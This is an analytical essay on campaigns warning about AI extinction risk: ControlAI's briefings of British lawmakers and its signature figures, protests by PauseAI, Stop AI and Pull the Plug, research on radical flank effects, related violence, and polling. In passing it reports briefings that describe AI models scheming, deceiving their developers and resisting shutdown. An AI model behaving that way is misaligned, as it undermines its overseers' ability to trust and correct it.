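In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got him and many others interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind raise money when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. He added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Altman was needling a critic and had an interest in making him look foolish, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he knew first-hand why he had helped start it.

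The story about DeepMind is plausible too. Peter Thiel, a billionaire investor, gave money to Yudkowsky's institute, and DeepMind's founders met Thiel in 2010 around a conference the institute ran. *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* describes Thiel as one of DeepMind's first large investors. It also lists Yudkowsky as an investor, but this seems to be a mistake, since by most accounts he only made the introduction. As for OpenAI, Musk had been warning about AI since 2014, and in May 2015 Altman emailed him that stopping its development was almost certainly impossible, so it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. They announced OpenAI that December. Five years later some of its staff left, partly out of concern about safety, and founded Anthropic, which soon became one of OpenAI's main rivals.

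In each case somebody who had heard that AI would be immensely powerful and dangerous decided that he should be the one to build it. It is much harder to say what would have happened without the warnings. The advances behind modern AI came mostly from researchers with no such motive. Hinton and his students showed in 2012 how well large neural networks could recognize images, and Google researchers invented the design behind today's language models in 2017. Google would probably have built powerful systems anyway, though perhaps some years later and with less competition. Some defenders of the early warnings think the world was lucky, because labs whose founders had at least heard the argument are better than a hedge fund or a company that never considered it. Yudkowsky does not seem reassured by this, and has blamed Musk's launch of OpenAI for destroying the beginnings of cooperation between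 researchers.

People who favor public warnings today can answer that the hazard depends on who is listening. Around 2010, the audience for talk of superintelligence was small and included an unusual number of people with the money or talent to build it. Most people who see MIRI's film at a cinema in 2026 can vote but can't start a frontier lab. AI companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars, so investors learn nothing new from a warning. MIRI also now warns that everyone will die no matter who builds superintelligence, in which case nobody would gain by building it first.

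This answer works better for voters and investors than for governments. Officials who accept that AI will be extraordinarily powerful, but not that nobody will be able to control it, have a reason to race. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario about losing control of AI, when an interviewer asked him whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. He said he didn't know, because if China did not pause as well, Americans might end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Some of Soares's friends took this as a sign that Vance was set on racing. Soares was encouraged that Vance was engaging with the real issue and no longer treating AI as just another industry that regulators might smother. MIRI has at least tried to address Vance's worry. It asks for a halt that binds every country, and its researchers have drafted an international agreement and studied how governments could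 verify that others were complying.

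## Asking lawmakers to say it publicly

MIRI named policymakers as its main audience in 2024. That September ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, began visiting British politicians one at a time. Its staff had no contacts in Parliament when they started. They told each politician that AI might cause human extinction and asked them to sign a public statement.

### What the politicians sign

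ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* first repeats most of the Center for AI Safety's 2023 sentence on extinction, attributing it to Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads. Supporters welcome specialized AI for science and medicine, but say that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They then ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

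The statement mentions extinction only when reporting what other people have said. Nobody can deny that in 2023 Hinton and the heads of the labs signed the sentence it refers to, so a cautious politician can support the statement without having a view on how likely extinction is. The strongest claim supporters make in their own name is about security.

Even so, the staffers and members of Parliament (MPs) who saw the text early told the campaign that nobody would sign anything containing that word. García Martínez, who leads the British campaign, admits in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that she sometimes believed them. By February 2026, more than 100 politicians had signed. The staffers and MPs had misjudged what their colleagues would sign, much as Americans misjudge one another's views on climate policy. But they may have been right about how colleagues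 would react before anyone else had signed.

### A 45-minute briefing

Most meetings with lawmakers come from unsolicited emails and persistent follow-up. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) explains that she doesn't open with the claim that AI could kill everyone, because the politician would ask how, and an adviser from a campaign group has little authority to answer. Instead, she shows the politician the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, points to the company heads who signed, and waits while the politician reads down the page. Some remark, "Oh, there's even Bill Gates."

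She then explains, as Soares and Yudkowsky's book does, how little developers understand the systems they train. She describes experiments in which models schemed, and compares AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which have to meet safety standards before the public can use them. She cites a YouGov poll, commissioned with ControlAI, in which 79% of respondents wanted a British AI regulator. She asks the politician to support the statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. One politician stopped her halfway through to say, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Since then she has tried to mention practical steps earlier.

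By her estimate, 80–85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, and had mostly used ChatGPT for simple tasks such as getting help with a speech. They were very surprised to learn that when an AI system deceives its developers or resists being shut down, no engineer programmed it to do so. Some were uncomfortable to find that the people building the technology had signed a warning about it. One was sure that a company's board would stop any dangerous project, because "That is what boards are for!" A staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones!" It is not surprising that the politicians had not read up on superintelligence, since MPs typically have only three to five staff, who spend much of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords (the unelected upper chamber) have none.

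If citizens consent to shared risks through the people they elect, those people need to know what the risks are, so a briefing is useful even when the politician declines to sign. García Martínez agrees with Soares that people who fear extinction should say so. But a politician whose only briefing came from ControlAI has heard one side. García Martínez has an answer for those who suspect company heads of hyping their products, but hearing her answer is not the same as hearing from a skeptic like Andrew Ng.

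### Why names might attract more names

A politician who says that AI might end humanity risks looking eccentric to journalists, voters and her own party. If 100 colleagues have already said something similar, she looks much less odd. ControlAI wanted from the start to create this kind of common knowledge. García Martínez describes a public stance as a "verifiable signal" that a politician understands the issue and wants others to know.

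It helps that the names come from across the political spectrum. The list includes John McDonnell, from the left of the Labour Party, and Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative, as well as Scottish and Welsh nationalists and two bishops. A Conservative who suspects a left-wing cause can see from the list that it isn't one. The list also includes Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, which should reassure anyone who worries that only people ignorant of AI policy hold this view.

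Politicians cite the list to show that others share their position. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a Labour politician argued for making the pursuit of superintelligence illegal, then added "I am not alone in believing this matters" and cited more than 100 parliamentarians. Sobel, a Labour MP, mentioned a coalition of "over 125" when he set out his position in July 2026. Both had already signed, so these examples show only that the list makes it more comfortable to keep speaking.

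The list can also mislead. About half the people ControlAI briefed didn't agree, and it publishes only the names of those who did. Anyone judging Parliament by the list could make the same mistake as the Vassar students who took their most vocal classmates to be typical. In May 2026 the list included roughly 46 of the 650 MPs, or one in 14.

### Testing the idea against the numbers

García Martínez says the first supporters were the hardest to win. Growth was steady from about 10 supporters to 40 or 50, and after that each new one took less effort, because existing supporters introduced their colleagues, and MPs saw people they trusted getting involved. A threshold model predicts this pattern. A simpler explanation is that the list grew because ControlAI held more meetings.

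Nearly all the figures come from ControlAI's own reports. lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* gives the fullest set, and lgonza discloses belonging to a community that collaborates with ControlAI. ControlAI (2025) posted updates as people signed. TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025) and Fortune (2026) give similar totals, though they may have got them from the campaign. But anyone can check the signatories' names, since the campaign's page lists about 120 of them.

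| Date | Meetings so far | Supporters | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | 70+ | About 25 (one in three of those briefed) | García Martínez |
| 11 November 2025 | Not given | 90 | ControlAI |
| 9 December 2025 | Not given | 100+ | TechRepublic |
| February 2026 | 140 first briefings | 100+ | García Martínez |
| 5 May 2026 | 160+ | 125 | lgonza |
| 30 July 2026 | Not given | 125+ | Fortune |

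The campaign gained about 25 supporters in its first six months of systematic briefing, 65 in the next six and 35 in the six after that. Meanwhile, meetings fell from about 12 a month in the first period to about 8 a month over the following nine months. So in 2025, at least, the list was not growing just because ControlAI was meeting more people.

The signing rate also rose. By May 2025, one in three politicians ControlAI had met had signed. A year later, lgonza put the rate for the whole campaign at 48.5%, excluding people who already supported the campaign before their meeting. That implies about 60% of the politicians briefed in the second year signed. This estimate is rough because some of the later signatures may have come from people briefed early on, and the 160 meetings may include follow-ups.

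The same figures suggest that many supporters signed without a briefing. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings produced a signature, that accounts for about 78 of the 125 supporters and leaves nearly 50 who signed some other way. lgonza attributes only 5 to 10 of these to emails from constituents. Some of the others may have answered an email from ControlAI, but the signatures without a briefing are the best evidence that support was spreading from one politician to another.

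However, the growth did not last. In February 2026 García Martínez wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster", but by then the list was growing more slowly than in the previous autumn, and between May and the end of July the published total hardly moved. ControlAI had begun to concentrate on a ban, so it may have put less effort into collecting names. It may also have run out of politicians who were easy to persuade. A threshold model allows for this, because people stop following one another when everyone left would join only if more people had already done so.

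The numbers also don't show that the names persuaded anyone. García Martínez mentions two other causes, deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. Her team also got better at briefing, and supporters presumably introduced the colleagues they thought most likely to agree. Any of these would raise the signing rate even if nobody looked at the list. ControlAI could test the list's effect by showing it to a randomly chosen half of the next 100 politicians it briefs.

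Some politicians who speak about superintelligence did not need a campaign to persuade them. In a speech carried by Westminster Brief, a hereditary peer urged the government to publicly recognize the threat of extinction. He told the Lords that he had first spoken about the subject in his 20s, after reading a book by an astrophysicist. A campaign can still help someone like him find allies.

### Canada, Germany and the United States

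ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canadian politicians goes further and calls for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence. According to lgonza, one staff member met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, and a series of parliamentary hearings on the subject followed. Few supporters were named at first, but one, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, a party that campaigns for Quebec.

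The German campaign is at an earlier stage. ControlAI's German page lists one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and its text still names Canada as the country that should negotiate the ban, presumably because of a copying error. In the United States, with little more than one full-time employee, the group briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of over 90 congressional offices in about nine months. Its founder, Andrea Miotti, writes in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that ControlAI has also shared a draft bill with offices in both parties.

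### From signatures to bills

Politicians give up little by signing the British statement, and they need only send a quick email to be listed. lgonza classes it as a demanding request, which seems like an overstatement because the government had already promised the policy. About half the supporters in Westminster sit in the Lords and don't face voters. Supporters' later actions are better evidence of how much they cared.

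Two of the campaign's supporters, Lord Fairfax and Lord Hunt, secured debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. Fairfax spoke of the risks of superintelligence, "including extinction" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). At the debate on 29 January, Baroness Foster, another supporter, thanked ControlAI for its help and noted that it was the second such debate within a month (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). Politicians can also raise the subject without joining the campaign. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP who is not listed on its page, opened a debate on AI safety in December 2025.

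Sobel has gone furthest. In March 2026 he proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill, with 11 co-sponsors from three parties, that would let a minister order data centers or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. On 8 September he introduced a bill, which ControlAI had drafted, to ban superintelligence in Britain. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill would create criminal offenses punishable by fines or prison and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel went on from supporting the statement to much more demanding steps, but he may have been unusually sympathetic from the start.

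Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of Sobel's bill. According to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter attracted fewer names than the statement, as one might expect, since it asked for much more. It is perhaps surprising that so many signed, and that some of them, such as the broadcaster Floella Benjamin, are not on the campaign's page.

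The bill was due to have its second reading, the first full debate on its principles, on 13 November. The government said it did not support the bill, and bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help. On 19 November Ben Lake, a Welsh nationalist and one of the campaign's supporters, led a debate on regulating advanced AI. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, called it the first on the subject in the Commons chamber.

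lgonza compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and found it among the fastest at recruiting politicians, given its small staff and unfamiliar subject. The comparison also shows how far it has to go. Friends of the Earth won 412 signatures from MPs, 64% of the total, for a motion on climate change before Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI has also worked mostly on politicians outside the government. Between late 2024 and the end of 2025, lgonza counted at least 530 AI-related meetings between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one between ministers and ControlAI.

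Ministers were noncommittal when supporters pressed them. In January 2026 one told Lord Hunt that people were still debating whether superintelligence was achievable (Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026)). Burnham, who took office in July, was not very interested in AI at first, and admits in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in his Cabinet. By 30 November he was telling MPs that AI was at a "tipping point". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to seek an agreement that humans must stay in control of AI.

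This was the most important change of public position by any British politician during the campaign, but there is little sign that the list caused it. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who attributes the change to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions and a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. The September letter had also asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency, so the campaign may have made the idea more familiar. He asked for independent checks, prompt reporting of incidents and a way for people to step in when AI goes wrong, but did not adopt the ban.

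A Commons committee came closer to what the statement asks for. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee recommended a regulator that could pause high-risk training and tests, after hearing former employees of AI companies describe the commercial pressures and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns.

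## Street protests

ControlAI's staff try to persuade politicians one at a time, in private meetings. Other people who worry about AI protest in the street, where politicians, company employees and passers-by can see them. Their crowds are far smaller than those at London's largest protests, but they have grown since 2023.

### The groups

The oldest group is PauseAI. According to *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026), Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and its name came from the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. By autumn 2026 it linked campaign groups in 17 countries, according to a *Guardian* report that Formosa Deportiva republished. Its members want to halt the development of frontier models, and they hand out leaflets, march and lobby, always within the law. In 2025 they held a mock trial of Google DeepMind outside its London office, with a judge and jury, accusing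 it of breaking its promises on safety testing, Al Jazeera reported. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* quotes Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist who runs the separate organization PauseAI US, as wanting to be "the moderate base" for other groups.

Two early members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, thought protesters should be willing to break the law. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman. In 2024 they founded Stop AI, whose members protest outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. On 1 September 2025 Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. *Inside the AI resistance* (Morgan, 2026) reports that he lived on vitamins and electrolytes for 30 days. A few days after he started, Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, began a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind in London. Neither company responded, but *The Verge* and *Business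 Insider* covered the strikes. Waite (2025) interviewed the London strikers in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, published in *Dazed*, a youth magazine whose readers probably don't follow AI policy.

Trazzi later started Stop the AI Race. Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026) quotes its single demand, that the head of every major lab publicly commit to a pause if every other major lab credibly does the same. A company asked to stop alone can reply that its rivals would overtake it, and Trazzi's wording removes that excuse. The writer Robin Sloan marched in July 2026 because he admired this demand, and he says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he would have stayed away from a march against AI in general.

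The group's demands have since grown. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reports that in September marchers urged San Francisco's mayor to declare a state of emergency over AI. In November they called for the United States and China to sign a treaty banning the development of superintelligence, according to an AFP report on the Greek news site Enikos.

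Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, set up the British group Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. By the following autumn it had about 300 members, mostly aged 20 to 40. Its *About Us* page describes it as non-violent and not anti-AI. The group asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then make binding decisions about AI. This is a milder demand than a pause, because an assembly could decide to build AI faster.

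Its tactics are rougher than PauseAI's, because its members disrupt industry events. In autumn 2026 two of them unfurled a banner and shouted "Pull the plug on Nvidia" at a London hotel dinner where an Nvidia executive was speaking, while a third filmed it for Instagram. Another member climbed onto a chair at an AI conference and made a speech that 153,000 people liked on Instagram. Maxime Fournes, chief executive of PauseAI Global, told the *Guardian* that direct action like that used by climate protesters was "extremely counterproductive", because AI companies could then call the protesters criminals and turn the public against all of them.

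### How many people come

Estimates of crowd size vary. News' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) reports that hundreds of people joined PauseAI's London march on 21 November, while ETV Bharat's *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues'* (2026) puts the number at roughly 1,000. Financial Express reported about 400 people at a San Francisco march in July, while Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation* reported just over 200. The table also draws on ReadWrite's *'Pause AI' protestors are fighting to put AI development on hold* (2024), Torrez's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), and News' *Hundreds march in London demanding government regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026).

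| Date | City | Organizer | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | London | PauseAI | About 20 | ReadWrite |
| 28 February 2026 | London | PauseAI and Pull the Plug | About 300 at the peak | Transformer |
| March 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | Nearly 200, by Trazzi's count | Financial Express |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | 200 to 400 | Financial Express, Hindustan Times |
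| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 14 November 2026 | San Francisco | Stop the AI Race | About 150 | Enikos |
| 21 November 2026 | London | PauseAI UK | Hundreds, perhaps 1,000 | A News, ETV Bharat |
| 5 December 2026 | London | Pull the Plug | Hundreds | A News |

London's crowds have clearly grown, but San Francisco's have not. The September march was especially poorly attended. It began at nine on a Thursday morning, when most people who worry about AI have to be at work. Even so, PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups jumped that month.

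### What protesters want others to see

Emma, a 28-year-old bartender, filmed the interrupted dinner. She had never taken direct action before, and joined Pull the Plug after a summer of alarming news about AI. "I want to show other people that they don't have to feel powerless," she told the *Guardian*. Ioan Marc Jones, the group's spokesperson, said after the December march that many people were scared and "they don't know what to do about AI". Katia Bravo, a student at Berkeley, told AFP at the November rally that the movement might sound like a whisper, but that many people whispering together make a lot of noise, and that there would be silence if the protesters stopped. She hoped to reverse the spiral of silence, in which people keep quiet because they think few others share their view.

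People who worry about AI may do nothing even when they know that others share their worry, because they think nothing can be done. Garrison Lovely, a journalist quoted in ReadWrite, watched a PauseAI protest in New York in May 2024 and found that most passers-by ignored it, but those who stopped were supportive. Their most common objection was that AI doom was inevitable. A poll showing that others shared their fear would have done little to change this view. A march might do more, because it would show them that some people who share their fear think acting on it is worth giving up a Saturday.

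A small crowd could also have the opposite effect. Africanews reports that the conference beside the September march brought around 43,000 people to San Francisco. A worried onlooker who saw two dozen protesters pass could reasonably conclude that hardly anyone agreed with her. Organizers could test for this effect by surveying onlookers before and after a march.

Some protesters want to influence politicians or companies more directly. Max Blair, an organizer interviewed in KTVU's *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (2026), said politicians and company heads were starting to push for restraint but needed "a groundswell of public support". In *Donate to help pause AI*, PauseAI US promises to make public demand for a slowdown visible and to shift the Overton window. Aleesa Carbo, a student and AI researcher who joined the July march, doubted that demonstrations alone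 were enough but hoped they would prompt people to contact their representatives.

People who work in AI have marched too, and in September the protesters called on staff at OpenAI and Anthropic to quit. An employee who recognizes a colleague in the crowd learns that this particular person is worried, which she could not learn from the anonymous signatures on the "Right to Warn" letter.

Protesters may be embarrassed by their message even while marching. At the November march in London, Chris, 33, told a reporter, "I know this sounds incredibly science fiction", before saying that superintelligence might "extinguish human life", according to Yeni Şafak. Soares thinks this apologetic manner teaches listeners to dismiss the idea.

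Not all the marchers fear extinction. Jacqueline, a bookkeeper at the December march, was worried about jobs, farmland and water. When Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, handed out leaflets in Brixton, he found that people were concerned about cognitive decline in schools and careless work in offices, and that mostly young people brought up "killing everyone". An onlooker therefore can't infer a marcher's beliefs from their attendance, just as readers of the 2023 pause letter couldn't infer much from a signature. In February, Fournes presented these differences as a strength, telling the London crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all concluded that AI should slow down.

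### Does direct action hurt the moderates?

Fournes thinks direct action harms groups like his, but it could also help them. The public might blame a movement's moderates for what its radicals do, or might find the moderates more reasonable by comparison. Sociologists call this influence of radicals on support for moderates the radical flank effect.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments, with 2,772 people, on whether a movement's radical group affects support for its moderate one. In the first, participants read about an invented animal rights group. Some read that it held peaceful marches, and others that it blocked the offices of meat producers, doused streets in animal blood and sometimes advocated violence. The researchers separately varied its demands, from better conditions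 on farms to an end to eating animals. Everyone then read an identical description of a second, peaceful group and rated it. The second experiment used the same design with climate groups, and its radicals damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars.

Average support for the peaceful group was higher among people who had read about radical tactics (5.25 versus 5.01 in the first experiment, and 73.2 versus 69.3 in the second, which used a different scale). Both differences are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants seemed to see the peaceful group as less radical by contrast and therefore identify with it more. In the first experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the radical group by about four times as much as they raised support for the peaceful group. Radical demands, unlike radical tactics, had no reliable effect on support for the peaceful group.

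Participants read the two descriptions within minutes of each other, which the researchers acknowledge made them more likely to contrast the two groups. No opponent tried to convince them that the groups were really one. Other experiments are less encouraging. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* describes three, on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, in which extreme tactics lowered support for the cause itself. *The Radical Flank* describes two more, which used fake newspaper articles. A violent flank helped the moderates in one, but in the other it only hurt the radicals.

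Studies of real protests have also had mixed results. The research group Social Change Lab surveyed the same 1,415 Britons before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25 motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also became more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group. But some people's interest in the climate may have been growing anyway, which could explain both changes.

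*Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists* (Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rate the attitudes of 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments towards Fridays for Future, the school strikers. When coverage of the road-blocking group Last Generation rose, readers of left-leaning outlets became friendlier to the strikers over the following weeks and readers of right-leaning outlets became more hostile, but neither effect lasted.

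People may also overstate how much disruption puts them off. In the University of Pennsylvania's *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests*, 46% of Americans said such protests lowered their support for climate action, and 13% said they raised it. But in an experiment, reminding people of the protests did not change their beliefs about climate change. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026) concludes that the group did not turn the British public against the goal of net zero, though its effect on support for the climate movement was less clear. Vandeweerdt's *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* reports preliminary results in the same direction from British adults who read real news articles about disruptive protests.

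Some of Simpson's findings probably carry over to AI. Pull the Plug combines rougher tactics with milder demands than PauseAI, and in both experiments, support for the peaceful group was highest when the other group had that combination. But interrupting a dinner is much tamer than throwing stones, so any contrast would be weaker. The experiments also provide little evidence that a very bold demand, such as MIRI's worldwide shutdown, makes milder campaigners look sensible. However, they measured support for groups, not which policies people were willing to discuss.

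The public knew climate groups such as Friends of the Earth long before anyone blocked the M25, but few people could tell PauseAI from Stop AI or Stop the AI Race. People are therefore more likely to blame one of these AI groups for what another does. *They're going too far*, an experiment with 1,407 Austrian adults, found that moderate climate activists gain support when they actively distance themselves from radicals. PauseAI does this, although it organized the February march with Pull the Plug.

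These studies also measured the general public's reactions, whereas many AI protests are aimed at lab employees, who may react differently when protesters criticize their employer.

### Money and party politics

Critics say the protests are manufactured. In *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, Welborn (2026) reposted a commentary on the September march in San Francisco by Leslie Eastman of the conservative site Legal Insurrection. Eastman thought the march's "carefully curated message and custom t-shirts" did not look grassroots. T-shirts are weak evidence that someone paid for the march, which drew only about two dozen people.

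The evidence about who funds the organizations is better. Goldman reports that the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) lists a recommended grant of $200,000 to Elmore's organization. Both organizations want a slowdown, and neither hides the funding. Pull the Plug's organizers told the *Guardian* that an anonymous person in the AI industry backs them, and the newspaper found that tech insiders fund several such campaigns.

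Insider money does not show that the protesters are insincere. A lab employee who fears the technology has reason to fund its critics and to hide this from his employer. But an investor who wanted to damage a competitor could also give anonymously, and outsiders cannot tell the two apart. The secrecy is awkward for a movement that says the public has too little information about AI companies. Pull the Plug could ease the doubt by letting an independent auditor check the donor's financial interests and publish the conclusion without naming the donor.

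Eastman also compared the marchers' predictions to "mass hysteria events" that "leftists" had promoted before. The London protests, at least, could easily look like a left-wing cause. Amnesty International and Black Lives Matter UK supported the December march, where people carried giant puppets of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and several members of Pull the Plug came from climate groups. Hunter Glenn, who helped organize the September march in San Francisco, wants AI safety to be a bipartisan issue.

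American voters are not yet sharply split by party on regulating AI. In Change Research's April 2026 poll, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats, but more of them favored it than opposed it. Campaigners could lose many of these Republicans if AI safety came to look like a Democratic cause, and the German comments suggest that disruptive protest could speed this up. ControlAI's cross-party list guards against this better than a march that includes a few conservatives.

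### Threats and violence

Two people linked to these groups have been accused of serious threats or violence. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to shelter in place after callers warned the police that Kirchner, the Stop AI co-founder, had threatened to "murder people" at its offices. Goldman reports that he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

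On 10 April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house, but nobody was hurt. About an hour later police arrested a 20-year-old man at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn the building down. The Next Web (2026) reports that prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and arson, and that his writings showed a fear that AI would cause human extinction.

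PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemned the attack and said the suspect had never held a role in the organization or attended its events. He had joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but a moderator had warned him about one that seemed ambiguous. Goldman quotes a December 2025 post by the suspect: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." PauseAI banned him after the attack. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026) called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

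Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence". She accepted that Elmore never advocates violence but objected to a film in which Elmore holds a sign saying humanity can't survive AI smarter than people.

The suspect's writings make it hard to deny that fear of extinction was part of his motive, but they don't show where he got that fear. Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, so a reader could have got the idea from the man whose house was attacked. People who believe the danger is real can't be expected to hide it because one listener in millions might turn violent, but it is fair to ask them to say how uncertain they are and that violence is wrong.

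Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, thought it would be wrong to blame the attack on the existence of protest groups. He told Goldman that officials who ignore people's concerns feed resentment, as they did with the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in 19th-century England. By autumn 2026 he expected anti-AI violence to become more common. Vandals had recently smashed windows at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and in April a gunman had fired into an Indianapolis politician's home to protest plans for a data center.

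PauseAI goes further and argues that peaceful groups prevent violence, because without them there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone". Valerie Sizemore, who helps lead Stop AI, likewise wants "to give people something other than violence to do". This is plausible for people who stay and take part. But Stop AI says the man accused of attacking Altman's house also joined its forum, where he asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. Someone told him firmly that it would, and he never posted again.

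## What warnings do to the people who hear them

People who brief politicians, join marches or pay for advertisements about AI risk assume their warnings will change what others think or do. Researchers have tested this by questioning an audience before and after a talk, showing people headlines, and asking them to choose between rival messages. Some of them are campaigners who hoped for a particular answer, and none of the researchers reports checking weeks later whether any effect had lasted.

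### What people already believed

Many Americans said AI might end humanity even before the one-sentence statement on extinction came out. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults about this possibility, and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. The same month, Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked 2,444 adults how likely AI was to cause extinction within 10 or 50 years. YouGov repeated its question in 2025. In early 2026, for *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*, it asked about "a technology" instead of AI.

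The highest figure comes from a Yahoo/YouGov (2025) survey of 1,770 adults in October 2025. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity.

| Date | What pollsters asked | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
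| April 2023 | Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 10 years | 9% moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
| April 2023 | Likelihood that AI causes extinction within 50 years | 22% moderately likely or more | Rethink Priorities |
| March 2025 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 37% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
| June 2025 | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |
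| October 2025 | Likelihood that AI will destroy humanity | 53% somewhat or very likely | SmarterArticles |
| February–March 2026 | Concern that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% very or somewhat concerned | YouGov |

The answers range from 9% to 53% partly because the pollsters asked different questions. Someone can think that AI will probably destroy humanity one day, but not in the next ten years. Another YouGov poll from April 2023, which set no time limit, found that 44% thought extinction by AI was at least somewhat likely, about five times the share Rethink Priorities found for the next decade. When YouGov repeatedly asked about concern, the numbers fell and then rose part of the way back, so there was no clear trend in the two years after the first public warnings.

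People also seem to hold these views loosely. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* reports that 61% of people in the October 2025 survey thought it likely that AI would keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control. At least 24% must therefore have thought both likely. The two answers are compatible, since a machine could be uncontrollable without being smarter than a person, but most respondents had probably never compared them. In 2023, Rethink Priorities worried that questions on such an unfamiliar subject might pick up "pseudo-opinions".

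Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. The rise came in the year when ChatGPT reached the general public and Hinton, Bengio and the lab heads spoke about extinction, so Pew's figures can't show how much each contributed. People kept issuing warnings for the next three years, but the share was still 52% in June 2026.

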